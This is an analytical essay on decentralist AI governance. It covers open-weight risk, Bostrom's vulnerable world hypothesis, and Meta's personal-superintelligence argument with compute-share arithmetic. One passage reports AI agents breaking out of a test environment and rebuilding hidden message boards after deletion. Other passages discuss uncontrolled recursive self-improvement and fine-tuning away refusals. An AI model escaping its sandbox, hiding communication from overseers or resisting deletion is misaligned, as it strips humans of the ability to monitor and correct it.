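# Decentralist visions of governance after AGI: open weights, personal superintelligence and d/acc

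## Why some people want advanced AI spread widely

Decentralist visions of governance after artificial general intelligence (AGI) are proposals for preventing any one person or group from controlling very capable AI. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability in most fields. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), a talk on the risks of transformative technology, defines it similarly, as a system that can quickly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly every intellectual task, except those, like tic-tac-toe, where people already perform about as well as possible.

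Mark Zuckerberg and Vitalik Buterin have taken the decentralist position furthest. Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants everyone to have their own superintelligent agent. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority, a programme he calls d/acc. Both argue against the older view that a sufficiently dangerous technology needs strong central control.

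### Open and closed models

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the model's weights has most of what developers spent that money to produce.

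With a closed model, outsiders never get the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter the requests, suspend an account or change the model overnight. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. There are levels of access between these two, and a few developers go further by also publishing their code and training data. Most don't, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) avoid the common label "open source" in *Beyond the Binary*. Without the code and data, an outsider can alter an open-weight model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

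A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that its model gives real help to people planning an attack. Hosting sites can take the files down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can continue to use it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

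Built-in refusals don't solve this, because a user who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of their own choosing, until it stops refusing. Licences are weak safeguards too. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Closed models carry a similar risk, because their weights could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that security may not hold against the most capable attackers.

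Releasing a model's weights is useful for the same reasons it is risky. Researchers can examine the inside of a model instead of relying on its maker's claims. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt one when no large firm would do it for them. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the capacity to build, evaluate and profit from AI beyond a few firms and countries, which is the benefit that matters most to decentralists. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the judgement that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. They leave out that this judgement covers only models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, whereas nearly all of the disagreement is about more capable ones.

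In early December 2026, the leading publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. Companies may well have stronger unreleased models.

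### Who holds it, who can stop whom, who makes the rules

If AI systems can do all human intellectual work, or much more, someone will hold the most capable ones. There may be no one who can stop that holder from using them to dominate everyone else, or stop a stranger from using a less capable copy to kill many people. Someone also has to make rules that bind everyone, including the governments and companies that would prefer not to be bound.

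No institution does that last job today. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on Matthijs Maas's book about global AI governance, describes an order forming among actors with different kinds of power, different goals and no shared plan.

Decentralists fear whoever ends up controlling advanced AI. In an interview quoted at length in the forum post *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Buterin says he takes seriously both the case that AI will kill everyone and the case that it will produce a totalitarian world government. The naive way to prevent the first disaster is to put all the power into one organization, but Buterin says that gives you a "big brother" nobody can escape. The post is by someone who worries mainly about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and had not thought this fear relevant before hearing the interview, which left them half persuaded.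 The people who want power most and fight for it most viciously tend to get it. A democracy in charge of an obedient AGI has to fail only once, if the person who then seizes control can use the AGI to stay in power permanently.

The argument that concentrated AI could permanently disempower people has merit but is incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes to catastrophe, notes that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. The argument must also explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The paper adds that wide diffusion is not automatically safe either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view of individual models, some of which could enable acute misuse if opened, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

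### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the clearest case for central control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck, and we would have no way to un-invent it if we did.

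In his main illustration, Nick Bostrom changes one fact of physics. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have shut the physics departments, but the expelled students would have speculated about the reason until some of them guessed it. Confiscating the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been close to impossible. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance and are executed on the spot if they possess the wrong materials.

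The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dead, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one, and it has three features:

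- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

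Bostrom sorts the dangers by how the damage comes about. Destruction may become so easy that the few people who want to cause it can do so. Powerful states may acquire strong incentives to strike first. Very many people may each do a little harm that adds up, as with greenhouse gases, or a technology may carry a hidden flaw. The article discusses artificial intelligence mostly as a problem of state incentives, including a race in which a developer launches an unsafe system rather than lose its lead. For open weights, however, the most important danger is that destruction becomes easy.

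Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, the people on whom deterrence does not work. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He suggests that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to do civilizational damage with a given technology. It might be one or it might be thousands, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty covers three to six orders, that is 5 to 10 per cent of the range, in line with his estimate.

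Changing people's motives will not be enough. Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe, although Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The two remaining remedies are policing good enough to stop any individual in time and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

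Bostrom gives the policing a deliberately unpleasant form, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can speak to the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, so covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its GDP. A state that refused to join, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates.

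Bostrom also thinks waiting for the danger to appear may not work. Such a system would take years to build, while a blogger could turn a new laboratory result into a recipe within days. One answer is to build the system early and keep it on standby, which Bostrom himself calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom gives no verdict on whether global surveillance or world government would be worth having, though readers often take his argument for advocacy. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the argument, protests that he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary given a black ball of a particular kind. Bostrom's summary goes somewhat further, saying that a general capacity to handle such inventions would require worldwide real-time surveillance, in some scenarios before the technology exists. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open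 question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that the remedies could go wrong. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, dissenters could be unable to escape an intolerant majority, and a world government in the wrong hands would be a single point of failure with no rival left to show a better way. For practical purposes he suggests starting smaller, for instance with background checks in some laboratories, or with a few closely monitored firms making DNA to order instead of synthesis machines for anyone who wants one.

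The irreversibility applies directly to open models, and so does Bostrom's point about secrets: when many actors can each publish on their own, the chance that at least one will approaches certainty as their number grows. If a hundred developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing some dangerous capability, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. Unlike a bomb, though, a set of weights may help people find a defence as well as help someone find or follow a dangerous recipe. Bostrom argues that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable, and d/acc is largely a bet on reaching that point sooner.

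Nielsen would ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time instead of whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it would have taken a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, Nielsen argues, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors. He accepts that surveillance has done a great deal for fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but he rejects relying on a trusted authority to run it. He looks instead for designs that limit the watchers, such as screening DNA orders while they remain encrypted. Bostrom similarly hopes for systems that several independent parties must jointly unlock. Neither thinks anyone knows how to do this yet.

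### Four meanings of "decentralized"

Arguments about spreading AI often go wrong because "decentralized" can describe at least four arrangements, and a world can have one without the others.

| Sense | What it means | What can still be central |
|---|---|---|
| Many users | Most people can use a capable model | One company may run it for all of them, on its own terms |
| Many developers | Many organizations can train models or modify published ones | They may all rent their computers from the same few firms |
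| Many owners of compute | Many parties own the chips and data centres that train and run AI | One government may decide what they are allowed to run |
| Many holders of political authority | No single body can make and enforce rules over all the others | A few companies may own the machines that everyone relies on |

In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the weights within days so that other organizations could host and adapt the model. Those organizations would need their own data centres or access to someone else's. The free download would not give them compute or expertise, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight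 models takes substantial amounts of both.

Influence is also easy to confuse with authority. Tse and colleagues count "decentralized governance" among the benefits of open weights, meaning that more people get a say in how AI is developed and evaluated. A university group that finds a dangerous flaw in a published model has a say in this sense, but it can't order anyone to stop using the model.

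Bostrom's scheme concentrates political authority but could leave users, developers and even compute widely spread. He thinks it would make further technological development safe in most cases. Giving everyone a model while a few companies keep the data centres would concentrate compute but leave political authority where it is now.

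## Meta's argument for superintelligence in everyone's hands

Mark Zuckerberg has argued for spreading AI in four texts since 2024, but what he proposes to spread has changed. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 post, he wanted open weights to become the industry standard. He called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) because it would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On safety, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and other large institutions can use their greater compute to check bad actors who have less. Individuals would gain access to AI, but these institutions would remain more powerful.

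Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, moved the emphasis from models to agents, and from having many developers, the main subject of the 2024 post, to having many users. It proposed that everyone have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach goals they choose. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on a dole. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, which Fortune read as a retreat from his position the year before. People can use an agent without holding its weights, because it can run on Meta's servers.

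In the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg put the two together. A short Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), outlined the argument on 28 July, and Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone* followed on 10 August. The essay promises free agents for billions of people, an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, and a return to releasing some open models. Zuckerberg says he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. He doesn't deny the dangers, but he thinks people have misunderstood what kind of problem they are.

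### From conflicting values to a balance of power

On what Zuckerberg calls the conventional view, the dangers are technical, and developers who take enough time can produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this is impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values and interests conflict, and no technology can align with all of them at once.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
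3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democratic government and in markets.
4. If a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, or if an AI itself holds that power, everyone else does worse.
5. Safety therefore depends on giving superintelligence to everyone.

People's values clearly conflict, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone if that means giving all of them what they want. No constitution meets a standard that high, yet people with opposed values still live under constitutions because they share some interests, such as not dying in a war or an epidemic. A superintelligence that protected only those shared interests would still have to settle hard cases, so Zuckerberg is right that it would never be neutral, but nearly everyone might still find it tolerable. In the Journal, Zuckerberg claimed that aligning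 a single superintelligence can't solve "most societal questions". Two weeks later he made the stronger claim that there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence.

Zuckerberg's fear of concentration doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still be a disaster for everyone except the person it obeyed. He points out that hoping for an absolute power to provide kindly for humanity has not gone well historically. For keeping control over AI, he thinks the most dangerous scenario is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even for responsible reasons, which would leave no other system able to check those models.

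The last step of Meta's argument is weak, because showing that one holder of superintelligence is dangerous doesn't show that eight billion holders are safe. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a software consultant who uses AI every day, calls the choice between one holder and everyone a false one. Governments could require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or regulate the riskiest uses without relying on a benevolent central AI.

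Competing interests also check each other only under certain conditions. This works best when the parties are about equally strong, the loser survives to try again, and somebody enforces the rules. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, uses the television series *House of the Dragon* to illustrate how competition can instead end in disaster. In the series, one family enforces a brutal peace while it holds nearly all the dragons. The family then splits, and the two sides, both with dragons, fight a ruinous civil war. Zuckerberg's argument leaves out this kind of outcome, although a fantasy plot is not evidence about AI.

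### Alignment as serving the user

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Zuckerberg thinks most labs have turned it into a way of enforcing a central set of values. His example is an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it treated standardized testing as unethical. Meta intends its agents to share the user's goals and values instead of the company's, within what he calls "important legal and safety boundaries".

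The complaint about the letter is reasonable. People disagree about standardized tests, and a software company has no good reason to settle the matter for everyone. But the new definition changes only whose goals an agent should serve. It doesn't give developers a way to make sure the agent serves them, and a company that can't reliably make a model follow the company's instructions can't reliably make it follow a user's either. The Platformer column's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds the power, when developers may not be able to control the systems at all. It cites OpenAI agents that set up secret message boards while breaking out of a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, makes the same objection in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay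 calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), where he asks why Meta thinks that it, or anyone, could control something so much more capable.

Zuckerberg answers that the market will solve this problem, because people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against them. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, the industry will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Daly replies that billions of people used Facebook, and that widespread use doesn't prove a product is aligned with its users' interests.

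The market argument is fairly good for faults that users notice, since an agent that keeps booking the wrong flights will lose its customers. The argument is poor for faults that users can't see, such as a slight preference for the maker's own products, or dangerous behaviour that appears only in a situation nobody has tried yet. Millions of agents running the same model would also share its hidden flaws, so they might all fail together when they were supposed to check each other. Zuckerberg partly allows for this when he says the balance would be better with several frontier labs whose models have different values.

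Aligning an agent with its user can be dangerous even when it works. If a user wants to kill people, an agent that faithfully pursues the user's goals is worse than one that disobeys. Only the legal and safety boundaries would stop it, and someone other than the user has to set them. Zuckerberg therefore still keeps a central set of values, though a smaller one than he thinks his rivals want. The remaining dispute is over how much that set should include.

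### Three contests between equals

Zuckerberg supports the idea of balance with three thought experiments. In each, he first imagines that only one party has a superintelligent helper, which would be unfair or dangerous. He then imagines that everyone has one, and expects the result to be better than today. The helper is a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert or, for a business, superintelligence in general. Only the lawyer example appears in the Journal article.

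If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation. A simple contest model, of the kind economists associate with Gordon Tullock, supports the claim about fairness but not the one about efficiency. Each side's score is the strength of its case multiplied by the amount of legal work it buys, and its chance of winning is its share of the two scores combined. If one side's case is twice as strong but the other side buys ten times as much legal work, the weaker case wins 83 per cent of the time. If both sides buy the same amount, the stronger case wins two times out of three.

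They don't make the system more efficient, at least in this model. Suppose legal work becomes ten times cheaper for both sides, and both have the same amount at stake. Each side then does best by buying ten times as much. Both spend the same money and have the same chances as before, and the court receives ten times as many motions. Daly predicts something like this, which he calls "automated attrition". It could turn out better. Two excellent lawyers who agree about the likely verdict may advise their clients to settle, and a judge could use AI to read the filings or could limit their number. But a judge can do that only because both sides have to obey, and much of the fairness in this example comes from the court.

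In his cybersecurity example, Zuckerberg says that one person with a security superintelligence could probably break into almost any system, whereas if everyone had one, they would harden and update every system. Attackers and defenders would be looking for the same flaws, but an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the defender has a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all 100 in time is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per flaw, it is about 90 per cent. A defender who is very likely to fix any given flaw first can therefore still be breached, and patching a database after a theft doesn't recover the stolen data.

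Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning engineers could prove it free of whole classes of flaws. Attackers would then run out of flaws to find, and giving everyone the same ability would favour defence. Until then, whoever attacks first may have the advantage.

For this transition, Zuckerberg relies on defenders being stronger than attackers rather than on equality. He says defenders will have more compute and sometimes more advanced models, and he wants the government to see new models before the public does. His general rule is that society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than bad actors. This repeats the 2024 argument. It may well be sensible, but it favors keeping some institutions ahead of everyone else, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

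Of the three examples, business best supports Zuckerberg's argument. Firms that compete harder produce better or cheaper goods, so customers gain even when no firm pulls ahead, whereas the extra efforts of opposing litigants mostly cancel out. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others. If every business had it, new firms could try many ideas that are now too expensive, and Zuckerberg expects small groups of people to run companies of significant size.

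Equal intelligence wouldn't make firms equal, however. Firms with more of whatever was still scarce, such as capital, data, factories, existing customers and compute, would win. Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be finite, and he thinks an auction will direct it to the uses that people collectively find most valuable. Daly objects that an auction directs it to whoever pays the most. PPC Land, a marketing news site that analysed the essay's text, notes that Zuckerberg leaves out the case in which everybody has access but some people have far more compute than others. An example is a court in which one side can buy ten times as much legal work as the other.

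Zuckerberg also argues from history that each wave of new technology has left more people with prosperity, health and freedom. Daly replies that workers had to fight for the eight-hour day, and that unions, public schools, social insurance and competition law distributed much of the gains. Both could be right, since technology can create wealth that spreads only through politics, but in that case handing out the technology isn't enough. In the report by Chan and Ortutay, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, partly as protection against AI-assisted hacking, but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

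In all three examples the loser usually gets another chance. A litigant can appeal, a hacked company can rebuild its systems, and a bankrupt founder can start another firm. Platformer complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that nobody can learn from and correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. For such harms Zuckerberg relies less on a balance of power, and would rather restrict dangerous physical materials than knowledge. The few people Bostrom describes whom nothing deters are also a problem for the theory, because a rival with equal power doesn't restrain someone who is willing to die.

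### When one lab improves faster than the rest

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his theory, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. In the 2025 letter he reported that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. By August 2026 he saw a dilemma. Any lab that doesn't give its AI substantial compute for this purpose will fall behind. But an AI that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of power. With a small part of the world's compute, it could then outweigh everyone else combined and would become the single superintelligence he wants to avoid.

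Zuckerberg doesn't work out how small the part could be, but the calculation is short. Let *s* be the lab's share of the world's compute, and let *m* be its efficiency gain, so that each of its chips does as much useful work as *m* chips elsewhere. The lab's effective compute is *sm* and everyone else's is 1 − *s*. Its share of the effective total is therefore:

*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*)

The lab matches everyone else combined when *sm* = 1 − *s*, or *s* = 1/(*m* + 1). For a gain of 100, that is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent of the world's compute. A lab with 5 per cent would have 5/(5 + 0.95), or about 84 per cent, of the total effective compute.

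| Lab's efficiency relative to everyone else | Compute it needs to match everyone else combined | Effective share if it has 5 per cent of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 4 times | 20 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 10 times | 9 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 100 times | 1 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent |

This complicates Zuckerberg's condition for keeping people in control. He writes that people must direct the significant majority of *intelligence* towards their own goals, and he proposes to achieve this by committing the significant majority of *compute* to those goals. The two shares are the same only if all compute is equally efficient. Suppose the world devotes 90 per cent of its compute to people's goals and 10 per cent to self-improving systems that are 100 times as efficient. People's goals would then receive about 8 per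 cent of the effective compute. For even a bare majority, they would need more than 99 per cent of the actual compute.

If the improvement spreads and people's own agents make the same hundredfold gain, people's 90 per cent of the compute again gives them 90 per cent of the intelligence. If their agents have gained a factor of 25 while the leading systems have gained 100, people keep about 69 per cent. So how fast improvements reach everybody matters at least as much as who gets the chips. Zuckerberg writes that labs copy and absorb each other's innovations within months, which helps his case. But he also writes that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, and if an AI is improving itself quickly, a very large gap could open in that time.

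Zuckerberg has two replies to the dilemma. The simpler is that several labs might achieve recursive self-improvement at around the same time and check one another. If two labs each have 5 per cent of the world's compute and both get the hundredfold gain, each ends up with about 46 per cent of the effective total, while everyone else, with 90 per cent of the chips, has about 8 per cent. Neither lab dominates, but the balance does not favour individuals. The balance also depends on timing. If one lab has reached a factor of 100 when the other has reached only 10, the leader has 78 per cent. Zuckerberg has little faith in this reply, because it works only if at least some of the superintelligences are benevolent, and he sees no clear reason to expect that.

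Zuckerberg puts more weight on how compute is allocated. Meta, the other frontier labs and sympathetic cloud companies would together build so much compute that they could keep up in self-improvement and still give most of it to people. Daly objects that a handful of companies would then own the overwhelming amount of compute that nobody was supposed to have. The plan also faces Zuckerberg's own dilemma. If a lab falls behind when it devotes too little compute to self-improvement, every lab has a reason to devote a bit more than it promised. A pledge to give most compute to people is unlikely to last unless outsiders can verify it and somebody can enforce it.

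Zuckerberg suggests a looser approach, in which labs carefully watch the objectives of any self-improving system, then coordinate and adjust if they see signs of harmful behaviour. He holds that such a system is by definition advancing its own goals, and that this isn't harmful in itself as long as the balance of power favours people. The definition is debatable, because an AI could do research towards a goal that people had set and could change. A large efficiency gain would also upset the balance he relies on.

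The factor of 100 is hypothetical, and Daly points out that Zuckerberg gives no mechanism, probability or timeline for it. Effective compute is also not the same as power, because a lab with 84 per cent of it would still need money, factories and people willing to do what it asked. Some research also has to wait for experiments, no matter how fast anyone thinks. But if a gain of that size is possible and one lab can keep it private for a while, a promise about chips protects people much less than it appears to.

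### LeCun's case for open models and Wang's warning

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who guided Meta's AI research for more than a decade, wants open models for a different reason. In March 2024, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a bigger danger than anything else. He expected AI assistants to supply most of what people read and learn, so he thought people needed many different assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

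LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, a dead end and is instead building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He still supports openness, and gave the keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026. In an article on the event, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) argues that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralized for most countries and companies to depend on.

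LeCun and Zuckerberg both fear control by a few companies, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. LeCun is not worried about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). If he is right, releasing a model that nobody can recall risks little, and the case for open weights is much easier to make. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so his argument depends on a balance of power to prevent misuse. Someone who rejects LeCun's low estimate of the danger needs a different argument for open weights.

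In November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers to get governments to ban open models and keep himself in control. He compared this to the Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun was replying to a post with a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, and that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. Amodei had told Congress that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor its use or take it back. LeCun's accusation is about Amodei's motives and doesn't rebut the point about recall, which is correct whatever those motives were.

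On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer in charge of building Meta's superintelligence, published a warning on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He posted it after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, quotes Wang's view that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Wang thinks the remaining limits are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation.

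Wang wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and its safety as the only problem left, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. He thinks a good outcome is possible, in which everybody has more agency, but that it probably requires the whole industry to depart significantly from what he called the "default path" (Sunil, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

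Wang shares Zuckerberg's aim of giving people more power. When readers reacted with alarm, he defended Meta's record by pointing out that the company had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Zuckerberg had called on all labs to use the vast majority of their compute for serving people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. If a lab kept a hundredfold gain to itself, that share would have to exceed 99 per cent to outweigh the lab's own use.

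His remark about a system 1,000 times smarter raises a further problem for personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg's balance is between agents that each serve a different person, and it protects people only if they can direct agents far more capable than themselves. Wang doubts that humanity could direct systems beyond some level of capability, but Zuckerberg sets no upper limit on the capability he wants to give everyone.

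The two also differ about speed, at least in tone. Zuckerberg wrote in August that any policy that slows American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead, although he allowed that a lab with a longer lead might be safer taking more time. Sunil reports that Zuckerberg has rejected Amodei's call for a global slowdown. But Platformer reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government in July 2026 for a framework for slowing development.

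The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that a handover to AI would be bad, but argues that every alternative proposed so far is worse or too unstable to last. The only exception Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Wang doesn't call for that, and Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure.

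## Who would hold authority under Meta's plan

### What Meta has released

Meta's Llama models, which first appeared in 2023, made the company the best-known American supporter of open weights, but their terms were never entirely free. Baseten, a company that hosts models for developers, notes that each version of Llama has its own custom licence. The Llama 2 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a rule that in practice applied to Meta's largest rivals. Daly recalls that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, spent years calling Meta's approach "open washing" because the licences restricted who could use the models and for what.

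Llama also disappointed developers. Meta then hired a new research team and turned to proprietary models it could charge for (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). It released the first, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Meta kept the weights private and, according to crypto.news, let outside developers use the model only by invitation. Zuckerberg and Wang both said later Muse models would be open.

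On 10 August, the day Zuckerberg published his long essay, Meta released a small open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and can run on a personal computer. According to Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse, meaning it trained Glimmer on the larger model's output. Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it commercially. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, a more powerful model.

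Those weights appeared on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which would fit on two such machines but not one. Meta released the model under its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free.

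Meta kept its promise, but by then Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights. Three days before Spark Open came out, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers can use them through Meta's servers and its coding product but can't download them. On 10 November, LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* listed only Glimmer and Spark Open as open-weight releases.

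In the autumn of 2026 Meta was selling access to its best model and publishing the weights of older or smaller ones, so outsiders could examine and modify those but not the models that mattered most to the balance of power. This fits the August essay, in which Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" open models, but not his 2024 hope that open weights would become the industry standard.

### Using an agent and holding a model

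Most people will encounter Meta's plan through Muse, the agent Meta launched in September 2026. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an assistant that can work across apps, draw on personal information and keep working on a task in the background. Users choose the task and what to connect, but Meta chooses nearly everything else. Daly argues that giving everyone access to a centrally controlled system does not distribute power.

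| | User of an agent on Meta's servers | Holder of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Meta can change or withdraw the model | The holder can keep the same version indefinitely |
| Refusals | Meta decides what the agent will not do | The holder can train the refusals away, though the law and the licence still apply |
| Personal data | Meta may see it, unless the private mode works as promised | Nobody else sees it if the model runs on the holder's own machine |
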